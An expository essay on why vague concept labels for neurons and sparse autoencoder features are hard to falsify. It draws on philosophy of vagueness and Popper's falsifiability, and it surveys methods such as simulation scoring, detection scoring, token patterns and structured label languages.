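# How vague concept labels limit the falsifiability of claims about model internals

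## What a concept label claims, and what makes it vague

A concept label is a word or short phrase that describes what one part of a neural network responds to or does. Researchers use these labels to learn what happens inside a model, and they hope to rely on them when they check a model for bias, edit it or assess its safety. In 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 gave a single unit of an older model, GPT-2 XL, the label "mentions of pizza and related food items". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) cites this label as an example of one that is hard to interpret.

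If the unit showed no activity on a page about pepperoni pizza, or a great deal on a page of tax law, that would be evidence against the label "food related to pizza". A strong response to "lasagne" is harder to interpret. It counts for or against the label depending on whether lasagne is a food related to pizza, and a tester who knows everything about both dishes may still be unable to decide, in which case the result doesn't show whether the label is right.

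### Where labels come from

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer until it can predict the next token. The activation of a part of the network is the number that part takes on while the network processes an input. The simplest part to study is a neuron, a single position in one of the lists. Neurons are often poor subjects for study because many of them are polysemantic. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) defines polysemantic neurons as those that activate in several contexts with distinct meanings. The usual hypothesis is that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

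Much recent work therefore labels the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. The SAE converts a list of activations h into a much longer list z = f(Wh + b), in which nearly all entries are zero. It then uses z to compute an approximation of h, ĥ = Dz + c. SAEs are commonly trained to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term measures the error in the approximation, the second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, and λ sets how much the second term counts. Each entry of z is the activation of one unit, called an SAE feature. Below, *feature* means either a neuron or an SAE feature, and a feature *fires* on an input when its activation exceeds a stated threshold, often zero. SAE features are much easier to interpret than neurons, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

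To label a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and ask a person or a language model what those passages have in common. People used to do this by hand, one neuron at a time. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 instead and published labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. To score a label, researchers usually ask a person or, more often, another language model to predict from the label alone which texts will activate the feature. The closer the predictions are to the feature's real activations, the higher the score.

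The resulting labels are short. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, re-examined 722 SAE features that human experts had labelled and found that the labels averaged just under three words. The experts had added notes to 70 of the features, and 39 of those notes hedged the label with words such as "mostly", "mainly" or "sometimes". Huang and colleagues found a different hedge, the phrase "related to", in more than 30 per cent of GPT-4's neuron labels.

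In the basic procedure, nobody decides where the concept stops. The writer fits the label to the passages with the highest activations and may never see a borderline one, such as a passage about lasagne.

### Borderline cases and the sorites series

Philosophers widely agree that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the entry *Vagueness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A borderline case is one to which the term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when all the relevant facts are known. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a man 180 centimetres in height, whose exact measurement doesn't settle whether he is tall. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined vagueness in this way in 1902. He wrote that a proposition is vague when there are possible states of affairs about which it is intrinsically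 uncertain whether the speaker would have regarded them as "excluded or allowed by the proposition". Peirce attributed this uncertainty to the speaker's unsettled habits of language, so a listener could not resolve it by learning more. His definition suits concept labels well, because a writer who chooses a label after seeing a dozen passages about pizza and pasta sauce has not decided whether it covers oregano.

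The sorites series, named after the Greek word for heap, is the classic demonstration that a term has no sharp boundary. It is traditionally credited to Eubulides of Miletus, around 400 BC. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap. Taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap. One grain is not a heap. Each statement looks true, but starting from the first and applying the second 9,999 times implies that one grain is a heap, which contradicts the third.

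We can build a similar series for the pizza label by sorting a thousand sentences, each about someone eating something, by how closely the food is related to pizza, from a slice of Margherita to a bowl of porridge. The label covers the first sentence but not the last. Neighbouring sentences differ so little that it seems absurd to count one food as related to pizza and the next as unrelated. But if the label never stops applying between one sentence and the next, it also covers porridge. Theories of vagueness differ over which step of this argument to reject. The series shows that a tester can't find the cutoff from the ordinary meaning of "related".

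Two people could even put the thousand sentences in different orders without either misusing the word "pizza". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that vagueness concerns which qualities count and how much each one matters, as well as where a threshold falls. A calzone is related to pizza because it is made with similar dough, oregano because it is in the recipe, and garlic bread because it is on the same menu.

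Letting the judge answer "borderline" as well as "yes" and "no" still leaves vagueness, because "borderline" has borderline cases of its own. Twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can name the moment when it begins. The sentences about food likewise have no first borderline case. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and some of them, including Crispin Wright, regard it as an illusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the observation that ordinary speakers never talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that speakers also avoid repeating the word "million", because the result is confusing even though it makes perfect sense. Whoever is right, a tester has a practical problem once two judges disagree about which sentences are borderline.

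### Ambiguity, generality and other look-alikes

Several problems other than vagueness can make a judge hesitate over an input. They need different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them from vagueness before designing a test.

A label is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. "Mentions of bats" could be about animals or sports equipment, and the label's author can settle the matter by telling the tester which. Vagueness can't be settled this way. A speaker who uses "child" can choose between the meanings "offspring" and "young person", but can't make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it; that would be a new, stipulated use. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity, because "tall" has many possible exact interpretations, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", which are much closer to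 each other than the two meanings of "bat" are. The first distinction is more useful for testing labels, because the author can clarify "bats" by saying what was meant, while adding a cut-off to "related" produces a different label. The pizza label is both ambiguous and vague, since it might refer to Italian food, to the ingredients of pizza or to both, and each of those meanings has borderline cases.

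Generality is breadth of meaning, and it does not make a label vague. The label "prime numbers" covers infinitely many numerals, none of them borderline. Such precise terms are rare in everyday language, and Mahtani (2018) remarks in *Vagueness* that anyone who wants them has to look to logic and mathematics. People also use "vague" to mean "too general", which causes confusion. For example, the instructions for the judge model in *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) set out a five-point scale of specificity, on which a "moderately broad" label gets 3 and a "vague umbrella label" gets 2. Elsewhere, the instructions give "things" and "terms" as examples of vague explanations. The scale mainly measures breadth, so a tester cannot infer from a low score whether the label has many borderline cases.

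Sometimes a label is precise enough, but the feature has no single clear meaning. Imagine a neuron that fires on pizza recipes and on court rulings. A judge given the label "pizza recipes" couldn't explain half of the neuron's activity. Fixing this would take a longer label ("pizza recipes or court rulings") or a better choice of unit, not a more careful definition of "pizza". Such problems with features are common. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen features from an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 3 27B model. For 155 of them, the passages with the highest activations had no sufficiently coherent pattern. The existing label was accurate for 23 of the other 45. One label can also fit many features. In the collection that McCann analysed, 101 different features had the label "plural nouns".

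Finally, the judge may not know enough. Someone who reads "He ordered a Diavola" without knowing that a Diavola is a pizza will hesitate until they check a menu. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such inputs relative borderline cases, because they are unclear only relative to one way of finding out. Absolute borderline cases are those that no possible inquiry could settle, and only these make a label vague. It's easy to mistake a relative case for an absolute one. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, but someone who doesn't know this may think the question of where it begins has no answer. A tester should therefore try to look up the answer before calling an input borderline.

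### What a label forbids

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats the description of a feature as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves. The best-known account of what makes a hypothesis testable is the philosopher Karl Popper's. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he described testing as deductive. Scientists derive predictions from a theory and compare them with experiment, and if a prediction fails, so does the theory that implied it. In the full book, he called the observations that a theory forbids its potential falsifiers, and he identified the theory's empirical content with the class of them. A theory that forbids more therefore gives more information about the world, and one that forbids nothing has no empirical content.

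Popper used this idea to compare theories. One claim is more falsifiable than another if it forbids everything the other forbids and something more. For example, "all planets move in circles" is more falsifiable than "all planets move in ellipses" because it is more precise. A circle is a kind of ellipse, so anything that refutes the claim about ellipses also refutes the claim about circles, while a planet on an elongated orbit refutes only the claim about circles. "All heavenly bodies move in circles" forbids even more because it is more universal, Popper's term for covering more objects.

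Huang and colleagues turn a label into a claim of this type by reading it as stating that the feature fires on *all and only* the inputs to which the label applies. In symbols, a(q) > 0 if and only if q belongs to the concept, where a(q) is the feature's activation on input q. The claim is false if the feature stays inactive on an input that belongs to the concept (the "all" half) or fires on one that doesn't (the "only" half). Widening a label from "pizza" to "food" makes the "all" half more universal and the "only" half less precise. These changes balance exactly, because a label with sharp edges forbids one of the two possible outcomes on every input, however broad it is. On this reading, a more general label is therefore just as falsifiable.

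A vague label rules out no definite result on a borderline input. If the feature fires on "lasagne", a defender can count lasagne as related to pizza, and if it doesn't fire, the defender can count lasagne as unrelated. Both are acceptable uses of the word. Suppose a tester draws up 100 inputs and 15 of them are borderline. A sharp label would have 100 potential falsifiers, one for each input, while the vague label has 85. Any exact boundary that keeps every clear case in and every clear non-case out rules out everything the vague label does, plus one outcome on each of the 15 borderline inputs. By Popper's criterion, a label with such a boundary is therefore more falsifiable than the vague one. Two different boundaries of this kind are not comparable with each other, because wherever they disagree about an input, one rules out firing and the other rules out not firing.

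No measurement is perfectly exact. Popper noted that physicists report an interval around each measured value, and that the ends of the interval are themselves small intervals. This resembles higher-order vagueness, but in measurement the uncertainty about the ends has to be several orders of magnitude smaller than the interval, or stating the interval would be useless. Popper added that purely qualitative estimates have no such guarantee, so their intervals stay vague. "Related to pizza" is a qualitative estimate. A tester can mark off a borderline region for it, but has no reason to expect the region's edges to be much clearer than the region itself.

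The usual ways of scoring labels tend to hide this vagueness. The judge prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) allows only the answers 1 and 0, and a text gets a 1 even if it is merely "related to" the concept that the label names. A judge model given this prompt will return a 1 or a 0 for lasagne, even though the label doesn't determine which is correct. That answer counts as much toward the score as the one for pepperoni pizza, although it reflects only the judge model's tendencies.

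Vague labels can still be refuted. GPT-4 labelled one neuron "color-related words", which is about as vague as the pizza label. Huang and colleagues found that the neuron did not fire on the colour word in "shades of magenta" but did fire in a passage about someone opening a bakery. Both results count against the label wherever one draws its boundary, because "magenta" is clearly a colour word and the bakery passage contained none.

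Magenta is as good a counterexample as most sciences get, even though a stricter critic might object that vague words never exclude anything outright. In one cognitive science model described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, learning that someone is taller than 173 cm eliminates every height below that figure, whereas learning that someone is tall eliminates none and only makes greater heights more probable. But sharp theories can't be conclusively disproved either. Popper conceded that a defender can always call the experiment unreliable or the discrepancy merely apparent.

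Vagueness makes a label harder to falsify, though not impossible, and how much harder depends on the test inputs. A test that uses only pepperoni pizza and tax law has no borderline cases, but almost any food-related label would pass it. Lamsiyah and colleagues reserve their highest grade of evidence for descriptions that hold up against "hard negatives", inputs that resemble the concept but fall outside it, and that distinguish a feature from similar ones. To find out whether "pizza" or "Italian food" fits a feature better, a tester needs inputs like lasagne, because both labels lead to the same predictions about pepperoni pizza and tax law. But it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers inputs like lasagne.

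## Writing down what the label forbids

To test whether a feature fires on all and only the inputs to which its label applies, someone first has to say which inputs those are. Huang and colleagues do this by treating the meaning of a label E as a set of strings, which they write ⟦E⟧. For "years between 2000 and 2003", the set contains "2000" and "2001", and also longer strings such as "the year before 2002". The claim about a neuron a then becomes: for every input q in a stated test set Q,

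a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ ⟦E⟧.

English has endless ways to refer to a year, so ⟦E⟧ is infinite and an experiment can test only a short list of strings. Here, Huang and colleagues suggest the numerals "2000" to "2003", plus strings the label doesn't cover, such as "pizza" and "$5.75".

The notation is more exact than most labels. Every string is either in a set or out of it, whereas "pizza and related food items" fits many different sets, some with "lasagne" and some without, so someone has to choose one. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the language model GPT-3.5 made many of these choices. One prompt gave it a list of words and told it to pick out those "related to the definition: color-related words", leaving it to decide what "related" covers. It picked "silver", which can be a colour or a metal.

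### Inputs, thresholds and the two halves of the claim

The definition makes explicit several choices that a bare label leaves open, including the test set Q. A label that holds on six strings may fail on a seventh, so a result means little unless the tester publishes Q with it. The tester also has to decide what counts as one input. GPT-2 XL's tokenizer splits "magenta" into two tokens, "mag" and "enta". Huang and colleagues take the highest activation on any token of a string, so a response to "enta" alone would count as a response to "magenta".

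The word "fires" needs a boundary too. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 9 on "pepperoni pizza", 0.2 on "lasagne" and 0 on "income tax". It fires on lasagne if the threshold is 0 but not if it is 1. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) counts only activations above half of the neuron's highest observed value. Activations are numbers, so this boundary is much easier to state exactly than the boundary of "related". But no threshold is uniquely correct, and a label can pass at one threshold and fail at another.

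Finally, the tester has to say whether the claim is that the feature fires on all inputs the label covers, only on those inputs, or both. Precision is the share of the inputs covered by the label on which the feature fires, so low precision counts against "all". Recall is the share of the inputs on which the feature fires that the label covers, so low recall counts against "only". GPT-4's highest-scoring labels did poorly on both, with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. Which claim matters more depends on the use. Someone who wants a pizza feature to work as an alarm needs it to fire on all mentions of pizza, while someone who concludes from its firing that the text mentions pizza needs it to fire only on those mentions.

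### Labels with several readings

Even "years between 2000 and 2003" can be read two ways, because English speakers sometimes include the endpoints and sometimes don't. Huang and colleagues include them and comment that such explanations "often need their own explanations". A neuron that fires on "2000" fits their reading and refutes the other.

They found the same difficulty in labels that GPT-4 wrote. One label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", might include question marks, with periods as the main example, or it might mean only periods. If the neuron fires on question marks, the narrow reading is false, and if it doesn't, the wide reading is false. Unless one reading has been chosen, neither result counts against the label.

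The label "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" has a different problem: no single input can refute its second half. The neuron could fire on "1995", or even on every year of the 1990s, without contradicting "mostly", as long as it fires on enough years from the 1980s and 2000s. A tester could replace the second half with "at least 70 per cent of the years on which the neuron fires fall in 1980–1989 or 2000–2009", which a sample of inputs can refute. The tester has to choose the 70 per cent threshold and decide that "2000s" means a decade rather than a century, because neither is in the label.

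The label "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" leaves the kind of relation unclear. Huang and colleagues suggest that it might cover words that begin with those two letters, or words with any English prefix of negation, such as "un-", "in-" and "non-". "Animal" belongs only to the first group and "unhappy" only to the second. "Anaerobic" belongs to both, so it cannot help a tester choose between them.

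GPT-4's labels often use the phrase "related to", which usually leaves unclear which relation is meant and how close it has to be. A tester can settle the first question by choosing a reading. The table lists the three readings of the pizza label, with inputs that would refute each.

| "Related food items" means | Refuted if the feature does not fire on | Refuted if the feature fires on |
|---|---|---|
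| Italian dishes | "lasagne" | "yeast" |
| Ingredients of pizza | "yeast" | "lasagne" |
| Italian dishes and ingredients of pizza | "lasagne" or "yeast" | "sushi" |

The inputs "lasagne" and "yeast" are enough to tell these readings apart. If the feature fires on both, only the third reading fits. If it fires on just one, either the first or the second fits, depending on which input it was. If it fires on neither, all three are false. Each reading therefore rules out three of the four possible results. The original label rules out none, since a defender could explain even a feature that fires on neither input by saying that "related" meant close relatives such as calzone. "Mozzarella" would have been a poor choice of input, because it is an ingredient of pizza and arguably also an Italian food.

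Choosing a reading settles the case of lasagne but leaves others open. Spaghetti with meatballs is an American dish with Italian roots, and cooks disagree about whether pineapple belongs on a pizza. To settle these cases too, the tester needs an exact boundary, such as "every dish in the index of this Italian cookbook", but nobody would defend that boundary as the meaning of "Italian".

### Concepts that a program can check

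Some concepts already have a boundary that a computer can check. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a small language model with a single layer and found a feature that responds to Arabic script. "Arabic text" would have been ambiguous, since Persian and Urdu use the same script. But the Unicode standard, which assigns a number to every character, keeps the script in fixed blocks. The researchers used these blocks to estimate, for each string s, the score

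log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ),

which is positive when s is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole.

Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. Arabic script's share is 25 per cent where the feature is barely active and 98 per cent where its activation is above 5. So the claim that the feature fires only on Arabic script is wrong for about one in five of the tokens it fires on if the threshold for firing is zero, and for about one in fifty if the threshold is 5.

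The "all" half of the claim is false. In a random sample, the feature failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". These are clear cases of Arabic script, not borderline ones. Bricken and colleagues found that the feature missed them because another feature specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the score, cut off at zero, was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match.

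A computed score can also be less accurate than the phrase it replaces. For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, the researchers based the score on a model of DNA as random strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The score missed sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases, although the feature responded to them. A tester who trusted the score would have counted those responses against the label "DNA sequences", even though the label was right.

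Bricken and colleagues say that they cherry-picked features that were easy to analyse, and that most others, such as one for text about fantasy games, would be hard to capture in a simple score.

### Patterns of tokens

Foote and colleagues replace the phrase with patterns of tokens, which a program extracts from a neuron's activations. For each passage that activates the neuron strongly, the program finds the token with the highest activation and keeps only as much of the preceding text as it needs to preserve half of that activation. It then blanks out the remaining tokens one by one to see which matter. A second language model suggests substitutes for those, and the program keeps any substitute that still produces at least half the activation. The result is a set of patterns, such as the token "everyone" after the token "except". A new text either matches one of these patterns or it doesn't.

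They built patterns for every neuron in a six-layer model, using ten passages per neuron, and tested them on ten others. They compared the patterns with two simpler methods. One predicts that the neuron will fire on any token that activated it in the first ten passages, whatever the context. The other also requires the same five preceding tokens. The table shows averages over the neurons in the first and last layers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated for each neuron before averaging.

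| Method | First layer: precision, recall, F1 | Last layer: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67, 0.84, 0.68 | 0.38, 0.68, 0.37 |
| Single tokens | 0.45, 0.89, 0.53 | 0.20, 0.81, 0.27 |
| Tokens with five tokens of context | 0.97, 0.13, 0.17 | 0.86, 0.26, 0.28 |

The patterns with fixed context show that exactness alone isn't enough. In the first layer, the neuron fires on 97 per cent of the tokens these patterns pick out, but the patterns miss 87 per cent of its firings. Neuron to Graph balances the two kinds of error better, yet its F1 score falls by almost half between the first layer and the last. Foote and colleagues explain that early neurons tend to respond to a few specific tokens in narrow contexts, while later ones often respond to more abstract concepts that many different words can express. Exact patterns therefore work worst on the neurons that people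 would describe with a vague word. The researchers suggest that a future version could match concepts by comparing the model's numerical representations of words, which would again raise the question of how similar two words have to be.

Other studies also suggest that exact patterns suit simple features best. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined the lower half of several models and counted how many tokens it took to account for at least 95 per cent of a neuron's activations. In the largest models, one to five tokens were enough for a substantial proportion of neurons, and a list of five tokens is a complete and exact label. A program can decide whether a word begins with "an", but not whether it is related to pizza. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

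Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied an improved version of the method to SAE features to catch labels that are too broad. In OpenAI's earlier work on neurons, one neuron activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covered every "stop" still got a high score. Checking a pattern takes far less compute than checking precision with GPT-4. The patterns' precision and recall varied widely between features. They were 0.97 and 0.56 for one feature, and 0.06 and 0.05 for another. Gao and colleagues conclude that the method captures only very simple patterns.

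### A structured language for labels

Huang and colleagues considered restricting labels to a less ambiguous fragment of English, but objected that readers would then need special training. They preferred an existing formal language, such as a programming language. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a language between the two, named after regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. Writers must specify the kind of match in each label. `[:symbol color:]` matches the exact string "color", `[:lexeme color:]` also matches forms such as "colors" and "coloring", and `[:field color:]` matches words for colours, such as "red" and "blue". Writers can put these elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional or restrict it to a context such as politics.

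Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe features of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 in this language and in ordinary prose, then tested whether texts written from each description activated the feature. The structured labels were no worse than prose on this test, within a margin of 5 per cent, for all three sets of features. The researchers could show the same for only some of the sets when they measured whether a description picks out texts known to activate the feature. The structured labels had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two methods of writing prose labels.

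The structured labels were also more consistent. When the model described the same feature from different samples of text, it produced identical labels 33.6 per cent of the time with the structured language, compared with 12.2 per cent and 0 per cent with the two prose methods. This comparison somewhat favours the structured language, because two long sentences can mean the same thing without matching word for word.

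The researchers also gave 24 AI experts from their own institution descriptions of 12 features. For each description, the participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. For 9 of the 12 features, they separated the activating phrases from the near misses at least as well with the structured labels as with the prose ones. For a feature that responds to times followed by "p.m.", everyone who saw the structured label included "p.m." in their phrases, but one person who read the prose label took it to mean any time in the evening. Participants asked more questions about the prose labels than about the structured ones, which weakens the objection about special training.

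The structured language helps mainly by reducing ambiguity, though some remains. `[:field musician:]` described a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift, but a reader could equally expect it to fire on "guitarist". The language also doesn't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` matches "Fruit" with a capital letter. New rules could resolve these ambiguities. Vagueness is harder to remove because a field is a conceptual category whose limits the language doesn't define. `[:field Italian food:]` has the same borderline cases as the English phrase. Boggust and colleagues found that labels use more fields in later layers, so the structured language becomes less exact at about the depth where token patterns become less accurate.

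### Rejecting broad labels

A researcher can discard broad labels instead of rewriting them. Meng and colleagues needed reliable labels to train a model that describes features, so they filtered labels from Neuronpedia, a public database. A judge model assessed each label alongside up to 12 passages that strongly activated the feature, then reassessed the labels that passed under stricter instructions, with up to eight passages. To qualify for training, a label had to score at least 4 on a five-point specificity scale, which rules out umbrella labels. The passages had to score at least 4 for consistency, and the label had to match at least 87.5 per cent of them, or seven out of eight. The researchers checked 50 of the retained labels by hand and found them generally consistent with the passages.

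Filtering raises the average quality of a collection of labels but doesn't sharpen any of them. It also tests only half of the claim, because the judge gets only passages from the feature's strongest activations, and never a text that the label covers but the feature ignores. Huang and colleagues found that a neuron GPT-4 had labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on "1959" but not on "2003". If all of the neuron's top passages contained years like 1959, the label could easily pass the filter.

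Strong activations may also fail to show how broad a label should be. Meng and colleagues describe a feature that Neuronpedia labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while their own model labels it "forever". In every passage, the most strongly activating token was "forever", which fits both labels. The labels differ on whether the feature should activate on "eternal", so a tester would have to try that word to choose between them.

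### Whether an exact replacement changes the subject

A critic could object that all these methods avoid the question, since a tester asked whether a feature responds to food related to pizza ends up answering a question about a cookbook index. Philosophers have had a similar dispute about explication, Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. De Benedetto (2023) quotes Carnap's advice to first make the old concept "as clear as possible" with examples and informal explanations, even though nobody can state it exactly. For a label, this means choosing the intended meaning before deciding exactly what the label covers.

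Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple, each to a sufficient degree. Pinder (2018) illustrates this in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* with Carnap's example of replacing "warmer", as people feel it, with temperature. Temperature is similar enough because things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature. Thermometers make it exact. It is fruitful because it appears in general laws such as the ideal gas law, and those laws are simple.

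We can judge each sharper label by the same requirements. The Unicode definition of Arabic script is exact and simple, and it agrees with almost every ordinary use of the term. The DNA score is just as exact but further from ordinary use, since it excludes some real DNA sequences. A list containing only "pizza" and "pizzeria" would poorly match "pizza and related food items". A list of 4,000 foods might match the feature's behaviour very closely, but it would be too complicated for a reader to learn much from it.

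The claim that a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ ⟦E⟧ is, like a law, a general statement about every input in Q. A replacement is fruitful here if this statement holds with few exceptions, including on inputs that nobody had seen when they wrote the label. Without the condition on unseen inputs, a tester could always get a perfect score by listing the inputs on which the feature had already fired.

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that trying to solve a philosophical problem by replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one is only "to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied that vague language had often created the problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*. Pinder argues that Strawson was making a subtler point, which is that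 everyday concepts serve broader purposes than scientific ones, so puzzles about them can remain after scientists have defined a substitute.

The objection has less force when the subject is a feature. A tester wants to know when the feature fires, and the wording of a description doesn't change its activations. If "Italian dishes" predicts them better than "pizza and related food items", the tester has learned something about the same feature. But the objection applies to a report that tests one description and publishes another. If researchers test `[:symbol pizza:]` but write about "the pizza feature", a reader may expect it to fire on "calzone", which the test never covered. Researchers can avoid this by printing the exact description they tested beside its score.

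If the replacement label reclassifies clear cases, a result that refutes it may still fit the original. Carnap allowed such changes, and biologists made one when they stopped counting whales as fish. Suppose the replacement covers only the word "pizza", and the feature fires on "calzone". That result refutes the replacement but fits the original label if calzone is clearly a related food. If the replacement classifies every clear case and clear non-case as the original did, an unexpected result on one of them refutes both labels, while an unexpected result on a borderline case refutes only the replacement.

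How similar an exact description should be to a label's ordinary meaning depends on the purpose. Pinder describes a distinction between explications that put fruitfulness first and those that put similarity first. Someone exploring a new feature can put fruitfulness first and adopt whatever exact description predicts the feature best, but someone checking a published label has to stay close to its ordinary meaning because other people already rely on those words.

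## Choosing inputs that could prove the label wrong

After deciding what a label covers, a tester still has to choose which inputs to test it on. The label "the word 'stop'" is almost completely clear, but it can score highly for a feature that ignores most uses of the word, because the usual scoring methods rarely include the inputs that would expose the mistake.

### Simulation scoring

OpenAI scored its GPT-2 labels with a method known as simulation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe step by step. GPT-4 wrote each neuron's label from the 20 passages, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most strongly. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then read the label and a set of scoring passages, without the activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between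 the real activations a and the predictions p over all the tokens:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)² ).

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. The scale doesn't matter, so if the real activations are 5, 0 and 10, predictions of 1, 0 and 2 get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues report that each neuron's label was scored on ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Random passages alone would have been a poor test, because most neurons fire so rarely that a small sample may contain no activity. Many neurons are also polysemantic, so no short label could account for everything they do. Including the top passages tests whether a label at least explains a neuron's strongest responses. OpenAI says a score of 0.8 or more means that, according to GPT-4, the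 label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the neuron fires on every input the label covers and on no others. Even so, few neurons had labels that scored this high (over 1,000 of 307,200), and the average score in one layer was 0.147.

### How broad labels pass

According to OpenAI's list of contributions, Leo Gao discovered the "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that GPT-4's labels were too broad. The label "stop" gets a high score for this neuron because the top passages all contain "stop" after a negation, so the simulator predicts activity in the right place. The random passages probably don't contain the word at all, so the simulator correctly predicts no activity. The test doesn't include passages that would refute the label, such as "she waited at the bus stop".

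Huang and colleagues calculated how unlikely such a test is to catch an error. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong. All five top passages contain "2000", so the label loses points only if one of the five random passages happens to contain "2001". If a share s of the passages in the corpus contain it, the probability of this is

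1 − (1 − s)⁵ ≈ 5s.

If 0.1 per cent of random passages contain "2001", a figure chosen for illustration, the test misses the error 199 times out of 200. The test would need about 3,000 random passages to have a 95 per cent chance of including "2001" at least once. Even then, one "2001" would lower the score only from 1 to about 0.91, assuming that the neuron responds equally to each "2000" and that each top passage contains a "2000".

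### Detection scoring

Detection scoring replaces the prediction for every token with a yes-or-no question about a whole passage. The research group EleutherAI sorted the passages that activate a feature into ten groups by activation strength and drew five from each. It added 20 random passages that did not activate the feature. A judge model read the label and a mixture of five passages at a time, and picked the ones it expected to activate the feature. The score is the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating passages that the judge picked and the share of non-activating passages that it rejected.

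Drawing passages from all ten groups corrects one bias of simulation scoring. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compared labels written from a feature's top passages with labels written from a wider sample. It found that labels from top passages were more specific but did worse on weaker activations, which a test using only top passages would miss. Labels from the wider sample were sometimes too broad to capture anything meaningful.

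Detection is much better at catching labels that are too narrow than labels that are too broad. For example, a feature might fire on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, and detection is likely to reveal this because some of the activating passages contain "won't stop". The label "stop" is too broad, but only passages with other uses of the word can reveal this, and 20 random passages will seldom include one. EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision.

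A balanced test also hides how rare the feature is. Suppose a feature fires on 100 passages in a million, and its label covers all 100 of them plus 1 per cent of the rest. With 100 activating and 100 random non-activating passages, the judge makes about one mistake, and the label scores about 99.5 per cent. Over the full million, the label covers 10,099 passages, but the feature fires on only 100 of them, a precision of about 1 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the rarity is realistic. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that activating examples make up less than 0.01 per cent of the relevant contexts.

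Random negatives are still common. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) used 10 per feature, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) had a judge separate 10 top activations from 15 random ones.

A language model can write harder inputs from the label. When EleutherAI tried this with 300 labels, asking for ten passages each, the passages for a significant fraction of the labels failed to activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as instructions for web development, but texts written from that label did not activate it. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These labels fail on clear cases, so they can't be defended as merely vague. But the test depends on the model that writes the passages. If it always writes "don't stop" when asked for "stop", the test will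 never include "bus stop".

### Sampling from the label as well as the feature

Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. To test whether each neuron fired on all the inputs its label covered, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the label and a sentence containing each. For the label "years 2000 and 2001", about half of the sentences would contain "2001", so it would be obvious if the neuron didn't fire on that year, an error that simulation scoring nearly always misses. To test whether the neuron fired only on inputs the label covered, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated it and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered each string.

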